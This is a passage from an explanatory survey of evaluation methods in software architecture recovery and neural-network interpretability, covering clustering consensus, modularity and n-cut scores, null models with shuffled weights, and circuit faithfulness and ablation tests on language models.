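The way researchers summarize repeated runs can also change how the techniques rank. The 2017 study reports averages, but *Comparing Software Architecture Recovery Techniques Using Accurate Dependencies*, a 2015 paper by the same researchers, reports each technique's best result. On the image-analysis program ITK, Bunch's SAHC scored higher than ACDC on best results (62 to 56) but lower on averages (46 to 55). ARC's best result on ITK was 59, and its average was 24.

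Taking each method's best result favours methods with many settings. For ITK, the researchers tried 15 values for ARC's number of groups and 15 for its number of themes, up to 225 combinations, but ran ACDC five times. The later study's averages have a different problem, because WCA, LIMBO, ARC and k-means received group counts within 20 of the reference's count. Someone without a reference could not choose that range, so these methods might do worse in ordinary use.

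### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods score much higher, mostly because they use more kinds of information. ClassLAR, introduced in *Embedding Software Intent* in December 2025, uses only the full names of a program's Java classes. A language model turns each name into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related names, and a clustering algorithm groups them. A repair step then merges single-class groups and reunites classes from the same package (Java's equivalent of a folder).

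ClassLAR was also tested against references that are easier to obtain. Since Java 9, developers have been able to declare modules in the language, so researchers can read the reference from the code instead of working it out over two years of meetings. On 20 such projects, ClassLAR's a2a score was between 11 and 21 percentage points higher than those of four other methods, including ACDC and ARC. This is a large margin for a2a, which usually gives different decompositions similar scores. ClassLAR did worse when it was given the full code of each class.

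However, the comparison isn't entirely even. The researchers removed file paths from the input of one competitor, SARIF, because developers usually keep a module's files in one folder, so the paths reveal the modules. The full class names that ClassLAR uses include package names, which may partly reveal the modules too. But over 90% of the source files in two large projects kept exactly the same class names when developers divided the projects into modules, so most of the names were available before the division.

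Jabeen and colleagues presented another approach, ARL, in April 2026. ARL trains a graph neural network that describes each file using information from connected files, and then clusters the descriptions. The network also receives words from file names, folders and code. The table compares ARL's median results across 100 runs with SARIF's.

| Program | Dependencies inside modules | MoJoFM, SARIF to ARL | Adjusted Rand index, SARIF to ARL |
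|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 61% | 76 to 92 | 0.39 to 0.76 |
| JabRef | 54% | 65 to 91 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| HDF | 45% | 62 to 77 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| TeamMates | 29% | 76 to 83 | 0.39 to 0.33 |

On Bash, both measures rise a lot, so the improvement is convincing. On JabRef, MoJoFM is 91, close to a perfect score, but the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance, is only 0.24. The reference has just six modules for 1,131 files, and MoJoFM only lightly penalizes results that split large modules into pieces. On TeamMates, one measure shows an improvement with ARL and the other does not. Jabeen and colleagues attribute this to the many dependencies between TeamMates' modules, which make the connections a poor guide to the experts' grouping.

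These scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones. For instance, the Bash reference here covers 292 files, while the one Lutellier and colleagues used covers 373. Algorithms now seem able to get close to some developers' modules. How close still depends on the program and the measure, and nobody can calculate the score for a program without a reference.

### Taking a vote

One proposed remedy is to run many algorithms and keep what they agree on. Mitchell and Mancoridis built CRAFT in 2001 for programs that have no reference decomposition. It works as follows:

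1. Cluster the program many times, for example 100.
2. For every pair of units, record the percentage of runs in which the two were in the same group.
3. Start a new group with the pair that was together most often.
4. Find the ungrouped unit that was most often together with any member of the group, and add it if the percentage reaches a threshold set by the user. Repeat until no unit qualifies.
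5. Start another group from the remaining units in the same way.
6. Put each unit that is still left over in a group of its own.

In the earlier five-unit example, M1 was always grouped with M2 and M4 with M5, while M3 joined the first pair in 57 runs and the second in 43. If the threshold is above 57%, CRAFT returns {M1, M2}, {M4, M5} and {M3}, even though M3 may never have been alone in any run. Mitchell and Mancoridis explain that a group of one means the unit has no consistent place.

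A fair coin tossed 100 times will often give a split at least as uneven as 57 to 43, so this split is not a reason to prefer the first pair.

The choice of threshold can change the groups considerably. At 50%, M3 joins M1 and M2, and the result no longer shows any uncertainty. At 40%, M3 still joins M1 and M2, M4 joins because it was grouped with M3 in 43 runs, and M5 joins through M4. All five units end up in one group, although M1 and M4 were never grouped together in any run. Anyone using such a consensus should therefore check the percentages as well as the final groups.

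### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

Mitchell and Mancoridis argue that agreement among several algorithms is likely to reflect the program's underlying structure. The argument would be strong if the algorithms' mistakes were independent. Suppose each of ten algorithms has a 20% chance of wrongly putting two particular files together. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten share the bias that causes the error, the chance is still close to 20%.

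The algorithms supplied with CRAFT are much closer to the second case. CRAFT came with two drivers, the components that do the clustering, and both use only algorithms from Bunch. The simpler driver runs NAHC repeatedly. The other divides its runs among ten algorithms: NAHC, SAHC, seven versions of a more general hill climber, and a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters good partitions to find better ones. The ten search differently, but they all look for groups with many dependencies inside and few between. If developers organised a program on some other principle, all ten could agree on the wrong decomposition.

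The main test of CRAFT illustrates the problem. Mitchell and Mancoridis used the ten-algorithm driver to cluster Swing, a Java library for building user interfaces, which has 413 classes and 1,513 dependencies. The consensus was very similar to the 100 individual results. Average similarity was 93.1% by EdgeSim and 96.5% by MeCl. It was lower by precision and recall, at 82.5%, with one run at 54.8%. Mitchell and Mancoridis took the high similarity as a good indication that the consensus represented the underlying structure of Swing.

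But a consensus ought to resemble the results it was made from. The scores show that the 100 runs mostly agreed with one another, which is useful to know because two Bunch searches can differ a lot on Chromium, but not that a Swing developer would recognise the groups. In the same paper, Mitchell and Mancoridis warn that Bunch may not give good results for event-driven programs, such as user-interface code, so they had reason to expect the runs to make the same mistake on Swing. They left the comparison with human decompositions to future work.

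The algorithms used in CRAFT don't have to be related, because researchers can write drivers for others. Agreement between Bunch and ARC would be better evidence than agreement between two versions of Bunch, since Bunch uses dependencies and ARC uses words, so a flaw in the dependency graph could not affect both. Even then, the result depends on which algorithms are included and how often each is run. If 90 of 100 runs used Bunch and ten used ARC, a pair of files that Bunch always put together would have at least 90% agreement whatever ARC did with them. Giving each family of algorithms equal weight would help, but someone would still have to decide which algorithms belong to the same family.

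Disagreement within the vote can be more informative than agreement. When runs of a single algorithm place a unit in different groups, as with M3, the algorithm's objective may not determine where the unit belongs, or its search may be unreliable. Comparing the partitions' scores can help show which, because the scores are equal in a real tie. A developer may also find the results for one unit useful without accepting the whole partition. In Swing, the class TimerQueue was grouped with JRootPane in every run but with MultiToolTipUI in only 14%, so CRAFT would suggest checking JRootPane first after a change to TimerQueue.

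When different families of algorithms disagree about a unit, it may still have a clear place under each family's definition. In the accounting program, a vote that mixed ACDC, Bunch and WCA would probably mark invoice_total as unsettled, even though there is a definite reason for each algorithm's placement. Running them more times would not resolve the disagreement. The developer has to decide whether they want to find what leads to the file, what it is most connected to, or what does a similar job.

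## Does the network's wiring show more grouping than chance?

Researchers can also score a partition without a reference decomposition or a second algorithm, by measuring how much of the network's connection weight lies within the partition's groups. But partitioning algorithms return groups even for graphs that have no group structure, so a score means little until researchers compare it with the scores of such graphs.

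### Three scores on one small graph

The normalised cut, or n-cut, is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups, which gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group. For two groups, an n-cut of 0.5 means that on average a quarter of a group's connection weight leaves it.

Modularity, or Q, is usually credited to Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan. It compares the connections inside groups with the number expected in a random graph whose units have the same degrees:

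Q = sum over all groups of [connections inside / m − (total degree of the group / 2m)²]

Here m is the number of connections in the whole graph. In the eight-unit ring from earlier, the input partition gives each group three of the eight connections and half of the total degree. Each group therefore contributes 3/8 − (8/16)² = 0.125, so Q is 0.25.

Dividing the software score TurboMQ by the number of groups gives its normalised version.

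| Partition of the ring | n-cut (0 is best) | Q | TurboMQ | Normalised TurboMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of eight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Input or output partition | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Neighbouring units in groups of 3, 3 and 2 | 1.17 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 61% |
| Four pairs | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 50% |
| Eight singletons | 8 | −0.13 | 0 | 0% |

Every unit in the ring of eight has the same position as every other, so the wiring contains no real groups. Modularity, Q, is still higher when the ring is split into groups of three, three and two than when it is left as one group. The group of two could start at any of the eight units, so eight different partitions tie for the highest Q.

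The n-cut and normalised TurboMQ both give a perfect score when everything is in one group, because no connections leave it. Researchers who use n-cut avoid this by fixing the number of groups in advance. Lutellier and colleagues checked by hand that none of their recovered architectures had scored 100% by having only one group. Normalised TurboMQ can also reach 100% when the extracted dependencies are incomplete and show no connections between groups. Raw TurboMQ has the opposite fault of giving higher scores for having many groups. When the ACDC software divided the Chromium browser into more than 2,000 groups, its raw score was 400 times higher than those of other techniques.

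A high score doesn't mean that a partition resembles the developers' modules either. On the program ArchStudio, the directory tree had a normalised TurboMQ of 26% and the partition from Bunch's SAHC had 76%, but the directory tree was far closer to the certified reference. Bunch searches for partitions that score well on this kind of measure, so its higher score mostly shows that the search worked.

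### How modularity can mislead

Modularity can miss small modules. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, show that merging two groups raises Q whenever the number of connections between them exceeds

(degree of one group × degree of the other) / 2m

which is the number expected in the random graph. Their example is a ring of 24 tight groups. Each has five nodes that all connect to one another, plus a single connection to each neighbouring group. Keeping the 24 groups separate gives a Q of 0.8674. Each group has a total degree of 22 and the graph has 264 connections, so the expected number between two neighbours is 22 × 22 / 528, or 0.92. The actual number is one. Modularity treats this as more than chance, and merging the groups in pairs raises Q to 0.8712. With fewer than 22 groups in the ring, the same merger would lower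 Q. Whether two groups count as one module therefore depends on the size of the rest of the graph.

Very different partitions can also have almost the same Q. If a graph has 20 equal groups with few connections between them, merging any two lowers Q by at most 2/20², or 0.005. If the groups form a chain, a partition can cut or keep each of the 19 links between neighbours, which gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to combine them. Many of these have a Q close to the maximum, and denser connections between groups allow more combinations. So the more modules a graph really has, the harder it is to find the best partition.

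Good and colleagues found this problem in the network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. The network's high-scoring partitions disagreed even about the largest modules. Differences in the two largest accounted for almost half of the average distance between partitions, measured by variation of information. Good and colleagues advise particular caution with deterministic algorithms, which hide such disagreement because they always return the same partition. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide for brain researchers, recommends building a consensus from many high-scoring partitions. As with CRAFT, the result depends on which partitions go into it.

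Modularity (Q) also tends to rise with the size of a graph, so comparing the Q of a small network with that of a large one is misleading. One map of 118 million web pages had a Q of at least 0.984, but this may only mean that the web is very unlike a random graph.

Even random graphs usually score above zero. The formula subtracts the average number of connections expected by chance, but any particular random graph has some areas that happen to be densely connected, and the search for the best grouping will find them. A fair baseline has to come from running the same search on random graphs.

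### Shuffling the weights

A null model is a randomised version of a network that shows what chance alone would produce. In their 2021 study, Filan and colleagues made null models of image classifiers as follows:

1. Train a network, divide it into 12 groups with spectral clustering and calculate the n-cut.
2. Shuffle the weights within each layer. The layer keeps the same weights, but they now connect different neurons.
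3. Cluster the shuffled network in the same way and calculate its n-cut.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 shuffled networks, and count how many have a lower n-cut than the original.

If the arrangement of the weights were random, a network would beat all 50 shuffles about once in 51 attempts.

They tested MLPs and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across an image. In a CNN, each node in the graph was a channel, the output of one filter. They trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random units, and some with a penalty on large weights. They also tested each network before and after pruning, which set 90% of the weights to zero.

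| Networks | Beat all 50 shuffles before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs without a weight penalty | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| MLPs with a weight penalty | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Small CNNs without a weight penalty | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Small CNNs with a weight penalty | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Larger CNNs (VGG) with dropout | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Larger CNNs (VGG) without dropout | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

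They also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Five showed more grouping than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and the sixth showed more than 99 of its 100.

A network can have a lower n-cut than its shuffles even when its groups are poorly separated. In pruned MLPs trained with dropout on handwritten digits, the n-cut averaged 8.35, compared with 9.25 for the shuffles. Dividing by the number of groups, 12, shows that an average of 70% of a group's connection weight went outside the group, compared with 77% in the shuffles. For ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet networks, the figures were 34.4% and 34.9%. The shuffled versions of ResNet-50 hardly varied, so even this tiny difference put the real network far outside their range.

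Results from networks trained with weight penalties expose a weakness of the test. In pruned MLPs trained on digits with one type of penalty, the average n-cut was 10.06 for the trained networks and only 2.72 for the shuffled ones. A lower n-cut is supposed to indicate better modules, but scrambling a network is unlikely to make its modules much better. With the other type of penalty, Filan and colleagues sometimes saw n-cuts near zero because the algorithm had split off small groups of neurons with almost no connections to the rest. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. Similarly uneven splits may also explain the low n-cuts of some shuffled networks.

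To narrow down where the grouping came from, Filan and colleagues also trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks couldn't learn the labels, and after pruning, none of the 20 was more grouped than all of its shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more grouped than their shuffled versions. So the grouping seems to come from learning, even of meaningless labels, rather than from the training procedure alone.

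A stricter null model shuffles only the nonzero weights of a pruned network, which preserves the pattern of connections. These shuffled networks had lower n-cuts than the ordinary shuffles, so some of the grouping came from which weights the pruning had removed. The trained networks that Filan and colleagues checked had even lower n-cuts, so the grouping also depended on the sizes of the remaining weights.

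The results for pruned MLPs also depended on the number of groups. They were similar with four, seven or ten groups, but with two groups, none of 40 networks showed more grouping than all of its shuffled versions.

### Do the clusters do anything special?

Low n-cuts describe only the wiring, but a module should also have a function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by clustering image classifiers' neurons using either their weights or the correlations between their activations. They split each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This control is necessary because ablating a large group, or one in a critical layer, would do a lot of damage whichever neurons it contained.

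They looked for importance, meaning that the network needs the group, and coherence, meaning that the group's neurons respond to related things.

| What they measured | Result compared with random groups |
|---|---|
| Importance: the loss of accuracy when they ablated the group | An unusual number of groups were very important, but the average group often was not |
| Coherence by class: whether ablation hurt some classes of image much more than others | Almost always failed, and groups were usually less class-specific than random ones |
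| Coherence by class: whether an artificial image designed to excite the group got a confident label | Rarely passed |
| Coherence by visual features: how strongly one artificial image could excite the whole group | Mostly passed, but weak or absent in small CNNs |

The result for importance is mixed because Hod and colleagues summarised it in two ways. The first tests whether unusually many groups rank near the top of their random comparisons, and a partition can pass even if many of its other groups rank near the bottom. The second compares the average group with random ones, with 1 meaning no difference. For a VGG network trained on ImageNet, this average effect was between 1.06 and 1.21, depending on the clustering method. For VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, it was between 0.68 and 0.96, so the average group mattered less than a random one.

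Hod and colleagues count the first kind of result as a success because it means clustering finds some specialised groups. That is reasonable for choosing groups to study more closely, which is how they suggest using the method. The result is much weaker support for the whole partition, because many of its groups may have no special role. The tests also cannot show what a group does.

These two early studies covered only image classifiers. More recently, researchers have studied the gap between wiring and function in networks small enough for them to control both.

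### When does separate wiring produce separate jobs?

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks with two modules of 100 neurons each. They let every neuron connect to all the others in its own module but limited the connections between modules. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore identify its own digit and send the other module only whether it was odd or even.

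If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist, then

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

With every connection present, Q is 0, and with none it is 0.5, the maximum for two equal modules. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- They retrained a small output layer to see how well each module could report each digit.
- They searched for the 5% of the network's weights most useful for recognising a digit and checked which module contained them.
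- They kept one digit fixed, varied the other and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

The first and third measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules existed. The second rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was around 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could have little or no specialisation, even though its wiring is clearly divided into two modules.

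In their later work, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used modules of 25 neurons in the equivalent experiment and replaced the search for useful weights with an ablation test. Specialisation was still weak at values of Q above 0.4. They then varied the conditions and found several that made a difference:

- If the two digits were strongly correlated, the modules didn't specialise, because knowing one digit already gave away much of the other.
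- Scarce resources encouraged specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised only once they were too small to recognise both alone.
- Specialisation changed over time. When the modules had many connections between them, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate. A module whose own digit had not yet appeared would start to specialise in the other one.

A single score for each module would not show these changes over time. The scores can also miss other divisions of labour. In some networks, one module determined every decision while the other supplied information. This arrangement scored low on the measures of specialisation because the deciding module needed information about both digits.

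These thresholds may not apply directly to ordinary networks, which have more groups, more complicated tasks and weights of different sizes. But at a Q of 0.35, about 15% of each module's connections go to the other module, and that was already too many for reliable specialisation. The average cluster in Filan and colleagues' pruned digit networks sent far more outside, at 70% of its connection weight. Some of those clusters may still have distinct functions, but researchers would need to test what they do.

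Groups of units can also specialise in function before their wiring becomes more separate. This happened when *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (November 2025) trained recurrent networks while discouraging two predefined groups of units from carrying the same information. Without that pressure, units responded to a mixture of both parts of a memory task, even though the parts were independent, so a task that people can easily divide doesn't necessarily produce separate groups of units.

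### Running the method on a network that has learned nothing

Null models can also test methods that don't use clustering. Researchers can run the method on a network with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2, and see whether it still produces a convincing explanation. If it does, the method's explanation of the trained network may not describe anything the network learned.

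Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One randomised version used the model's weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the layers that convert tokens to and from activations.

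A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers scored each explanation by whether a model could use it to recognise the tokens that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random input vector every time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated. Explanations then scored close to chance.

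This suggests the scores partly reflect patterns in the text. Words recur, and a random network can pass that pattern through its layers without learning anything. An autoencoder could then find a feature for a particular word, and the explanation "responds to this word" would be accurate.

Heap and colleagues distinguished trained models from randomised ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. This revealed something the trained models had learned that the usual scores missed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Features in the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth.

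A different control randomises part of the autoencoder and leaves the network unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one part kept its random starting values. On a test of how well small sets of features could detect chosen concepts, the partly random versions scored within 3–8% of the fully trained ones. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

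*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to photographs of people. The scientists had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the problem by running a BERT language model with random weights on 300 film reviews. Some of the model's activity seemed to correlate with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on its activations did better than chance.

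A correction for multiple tests should remove those weak correlations. It won't help when an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network, so the paper recommends using randomised networks as the baseline. Researchers can randomise every weight, reset a single block, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained version of the model, and each comparison rules out a different explanation. Tests of circuits use random circuits for a similar purpose.

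The paper calls this kind of correction "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations may all beat the baseline. For instance, the input and output partitions of the eight-unit ring have the same n-cut, so either both or neither would pass a comparison with shuffled weights.

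## What does intervening on a module prove?

A low n-cut can show that a group of units is unusually well separated, but not what the group does. To find that out, researchers ablate the group, or everything outside it, and measure how the output changes. This gives direct evidence of cause and effect, but what it proves depends on what they remove, what they replace it with and which behaviour they measure.

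### One network, several criteria

A made-up network has four components, P, Q, S and T. It scores one point on a task if P or Q works, and another if S and T both work, so the intact network scores 2.

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when everything else is ablated. Either P or Q alone can produce the first point, so P is sufficient for it but not necessary. The second point requires both S and T, so S is necessary for it but not sufficient.

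Faithfulness expresses sufficiency as a number:

faithfulness = score of the circuit with everything else ablated / score of the full model

Researchers often first subtract the model's score on a corrupted prompt from both scores, so that a circuit's score excludes what the model would output anyway.

| Circuit | Score on its own | Faithfulness | Network's score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, T | 2 | 100% | 1 |
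| P, Q, S | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| P, Q, S, T | 2 | 100% | 0 |

The circuit of P, S and T is perfectly faithful, but the network still scores one point without it because Q remains. Removing P, Q and S reduces the network's score to zero, but those three components alone reach only half the full score.

The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used catches omissions like Q. For every set K of the circuit's components, this difference should be small:

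incompleteness = |score of the circuit without K − score of the model without K|

If K contains only P, the score of the circuit made up of P, S and T drops to 1, while the network still scores 2. The incompleteness is therefore 1, half the full score.

Minimality guards against unnecessary components. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which this difference is large:

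|score of the circuit without K − score of the circuit without K and v|

The circuit of all four components passes. Removing P alone changes nothing, but removing P after Q costs a point.

Faithfulness can favour the less complete of two circuits. Wang and colleagues tried a shortened circuit for indirect object identification, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was within 0.46. But when they knocked out whole classes of heads from both the model and the shortened circuit, the model did much better.

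*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this reasoning to any circuit made of logical gates. The smallest faithful circuit needs every edge into an AND gate but only one edge into each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs the reverse. "Complete" must mean something different here, since one edge into an AND gate cannot produce the behaviour alone. It seems to mean that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, as removing P, Q and S does. Two papers that call a circuit complete may therefore have run different tests.

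### How backups hide necessity

A researcher who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither P nor Q matters, although the network needs one of them. The name movers in GPT-2 small have backups of this kind. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three main name movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

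Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate twice:

score = size of the candidate's effect after removing the main components − size of its effect in the intact model

In the made-up network, where P is the main component, ablating Q has no effect on performance while P is intact but lowers it by one point once P is removed, so Q scores 1. Ablating T lowers performance by one point in both cases, so T scores 0. A useless component also scores 0. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single components in an intact model can be identical for a dormant backup and a useless component, so ablating a component again after removing the main one provides information that the first ablation cannot.

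On GPT-2 small, this score separated the eight known backups from the other candidate heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the score's area to about 0.40, so the result depended on removing the right heads. Adding the heads found this way to the incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the researcher has to know which main components to remove, so this method could miss a backup for an undiscovered component.

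A network can also compensate without a backup component. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that some of the recovery after the loss of the name mover heads comes from heads that normally push against the right answer, and push less when there is less signal to suppress. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy compensation on ordinary text, in many later layers of several models. A small drop in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and recovery does not prove that another component does the same job.

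### States the network never normally enters

Interventions can also mislead by creating activity that no real input would produce. Suppose that the natural activations of two units, x and y, fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching x from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a similar example and prove that, for almost any shape of the natural region, enough swaps of this kind will produce activations outside it. They also found that three common methods produced unnatural activations in real networks.

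The patched state (1, 1) is harmless if later layers use only x − y, because it then has the same effect as the natural state (0, 0). But suppose a later unit switches on only when x + y exceeds 1.5. No point in the circle reaches that value, so the unit is always off in normal use, but the patched state switches it on. If the unit pushes the output towards the expected answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. Grant and colleagues stress that whether such a departure matters depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

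Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could disable them to see which interventions relied on them. They focused mainly on distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation until swapping one subspace between two prompts produces the expected answer.

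On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways when those pathways drove individual units outside their normal range. On this task, the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one was worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes.

Hidden pathways seem much rarer in unaltered models. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and checked whether the intervention's result disappeared. It disappeared for at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it disappeared for about 30% of successful interventions on subject-verb agreement when they barred DAS from the subspace that carried the information. The low figures are encouraging but not conclusive, because the check often fails when every neuron stays in its normal range and only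 the combination is unnatural.

### Putting published circuits to statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the causal criteria into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should beat each other about equally often across examples.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on an example should be unrelated to the full model's score.
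- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

They tested four circuits that people had found in trained transformers, and two in small transformers whose weights came from a written program.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programmed circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
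| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always gets 99% of the model's score therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest would pass. The equivalence and independence tests also assume that the circuit is ideal unless there is enough evidence against it, so a circuit could pass because there were too few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

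The minimality test also differs from Wang and colleagues' criterion. It removes one edge at a time from the circuit, so it would count an edge from P as unnecessary whenever Q was present. Some edges that fail the test may therefore be backups. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the date circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object identification circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

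Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the first, the circuits for dates and indirect objects were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which usually miss something essential. So these two circuits are far from arbitrary, even though they fail every ideal test. In the second, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, removing the whole model did less damage on two tasks than removing only the circuit. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros, so damage alone was not a reliable measure of a circuit's quality.

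### The same circuit with different scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that faithfulness also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what values to substitute, and whether to treat each position in the text separately. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

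The circuit for indirect object identification had originally scored 87%. Miller and colleagues changed the details one at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. With separate text positions, which best matched the original claim about the circuit, the median was well over 100%.
- Substituting activations from another prompt gave lower scores than substituting averages.
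- Ablating at every position gave lower scores than respecting the positions named in the circuit.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores than averaging first.

A score over 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and some were in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher later traced many of the extreme values to division by tiny numbers. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping all the edges that leave a selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

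These differences partly reflect what each kind of ablation removes. One of the programmed transformers calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. An edge from its input carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every prompt. Substituting activations from another prompt leaves that information intact, so the edge seems unnecessary, but substituting zeros destroys it and makes the edge essential. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit to grade algorithms that substituted activations from another prompt, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both the circuit and the algorithms, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

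The choice of ablation partly defines the task. To study how the model decides to output a name at all, a researcher should replace the module's output with zeros. Averages from similar prompts are the better replacement for studying how the model chooses between two names, given that it will output one.

Newer benchmarks standardise some of these choices. *MIB* (2025) measures faithfulness, f, at many circuit sizes and reports two scores, where k is the proportion of the model's edges in the circuit:

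circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under f as k goes from 0 to 1

circuit-model distance (CMD) = area between f and 1 over the same range

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at nearly every size because they omit heads that make the right answer less likely, while another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9. The first method has the better CPR (1.3 versus 0.9), but the second has the better CMD (0.1 versus 0.3, where 0 is perfect). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help the model do a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including unwanted behaviour. Averaging over sizes avoids an arbitrary choice of circuit size, but the result still depends on the ablation and the prompts.

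### Double dissociation

A large drop in performance on a task after ablating a module does not show that the module is specialised for that task, because the ablation might impair every other task too. If ablating module A ruins task A and leaves task B intact, the evidence is better, but task A might simply be more fragile. A double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs only task A and damage to B impairs only task B, largely rules that out. Neuroscientists have long used this standard with brain injuries.

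Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, apply it to artificial networks. They divide a layer's activity into a part for each of two tasks and a residual part for everything else. They look for this division at three levels:

- Neurons: each neuron belongs to one part.
- Rotations: the parts are subspaces at right angles to one another. This would separate a task that uses x + y from one that uses x − y.
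- Linear maps: the subspaces can meet at other angles. This would separate a task that uses x from one that uses x + y, which no rotation can do. The search limits how much the map can stretch some directions relative to others.

Each level includes the previous one as a special case, so the search becomes more flexible at each step.

In their tests on recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry their activity forward, Saha and colleagues train the division so that a simple readout can solve each task from its own part. They then set one part to zero at every step while the network runs, and measure accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index is

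index = smaller of the two intended drops − larger of the two unintended drops

with any negative result counted as 0. For example, they trained ten networks to report either the direction of motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. With linear maps, the average accuracies were:

| Part set to zero | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
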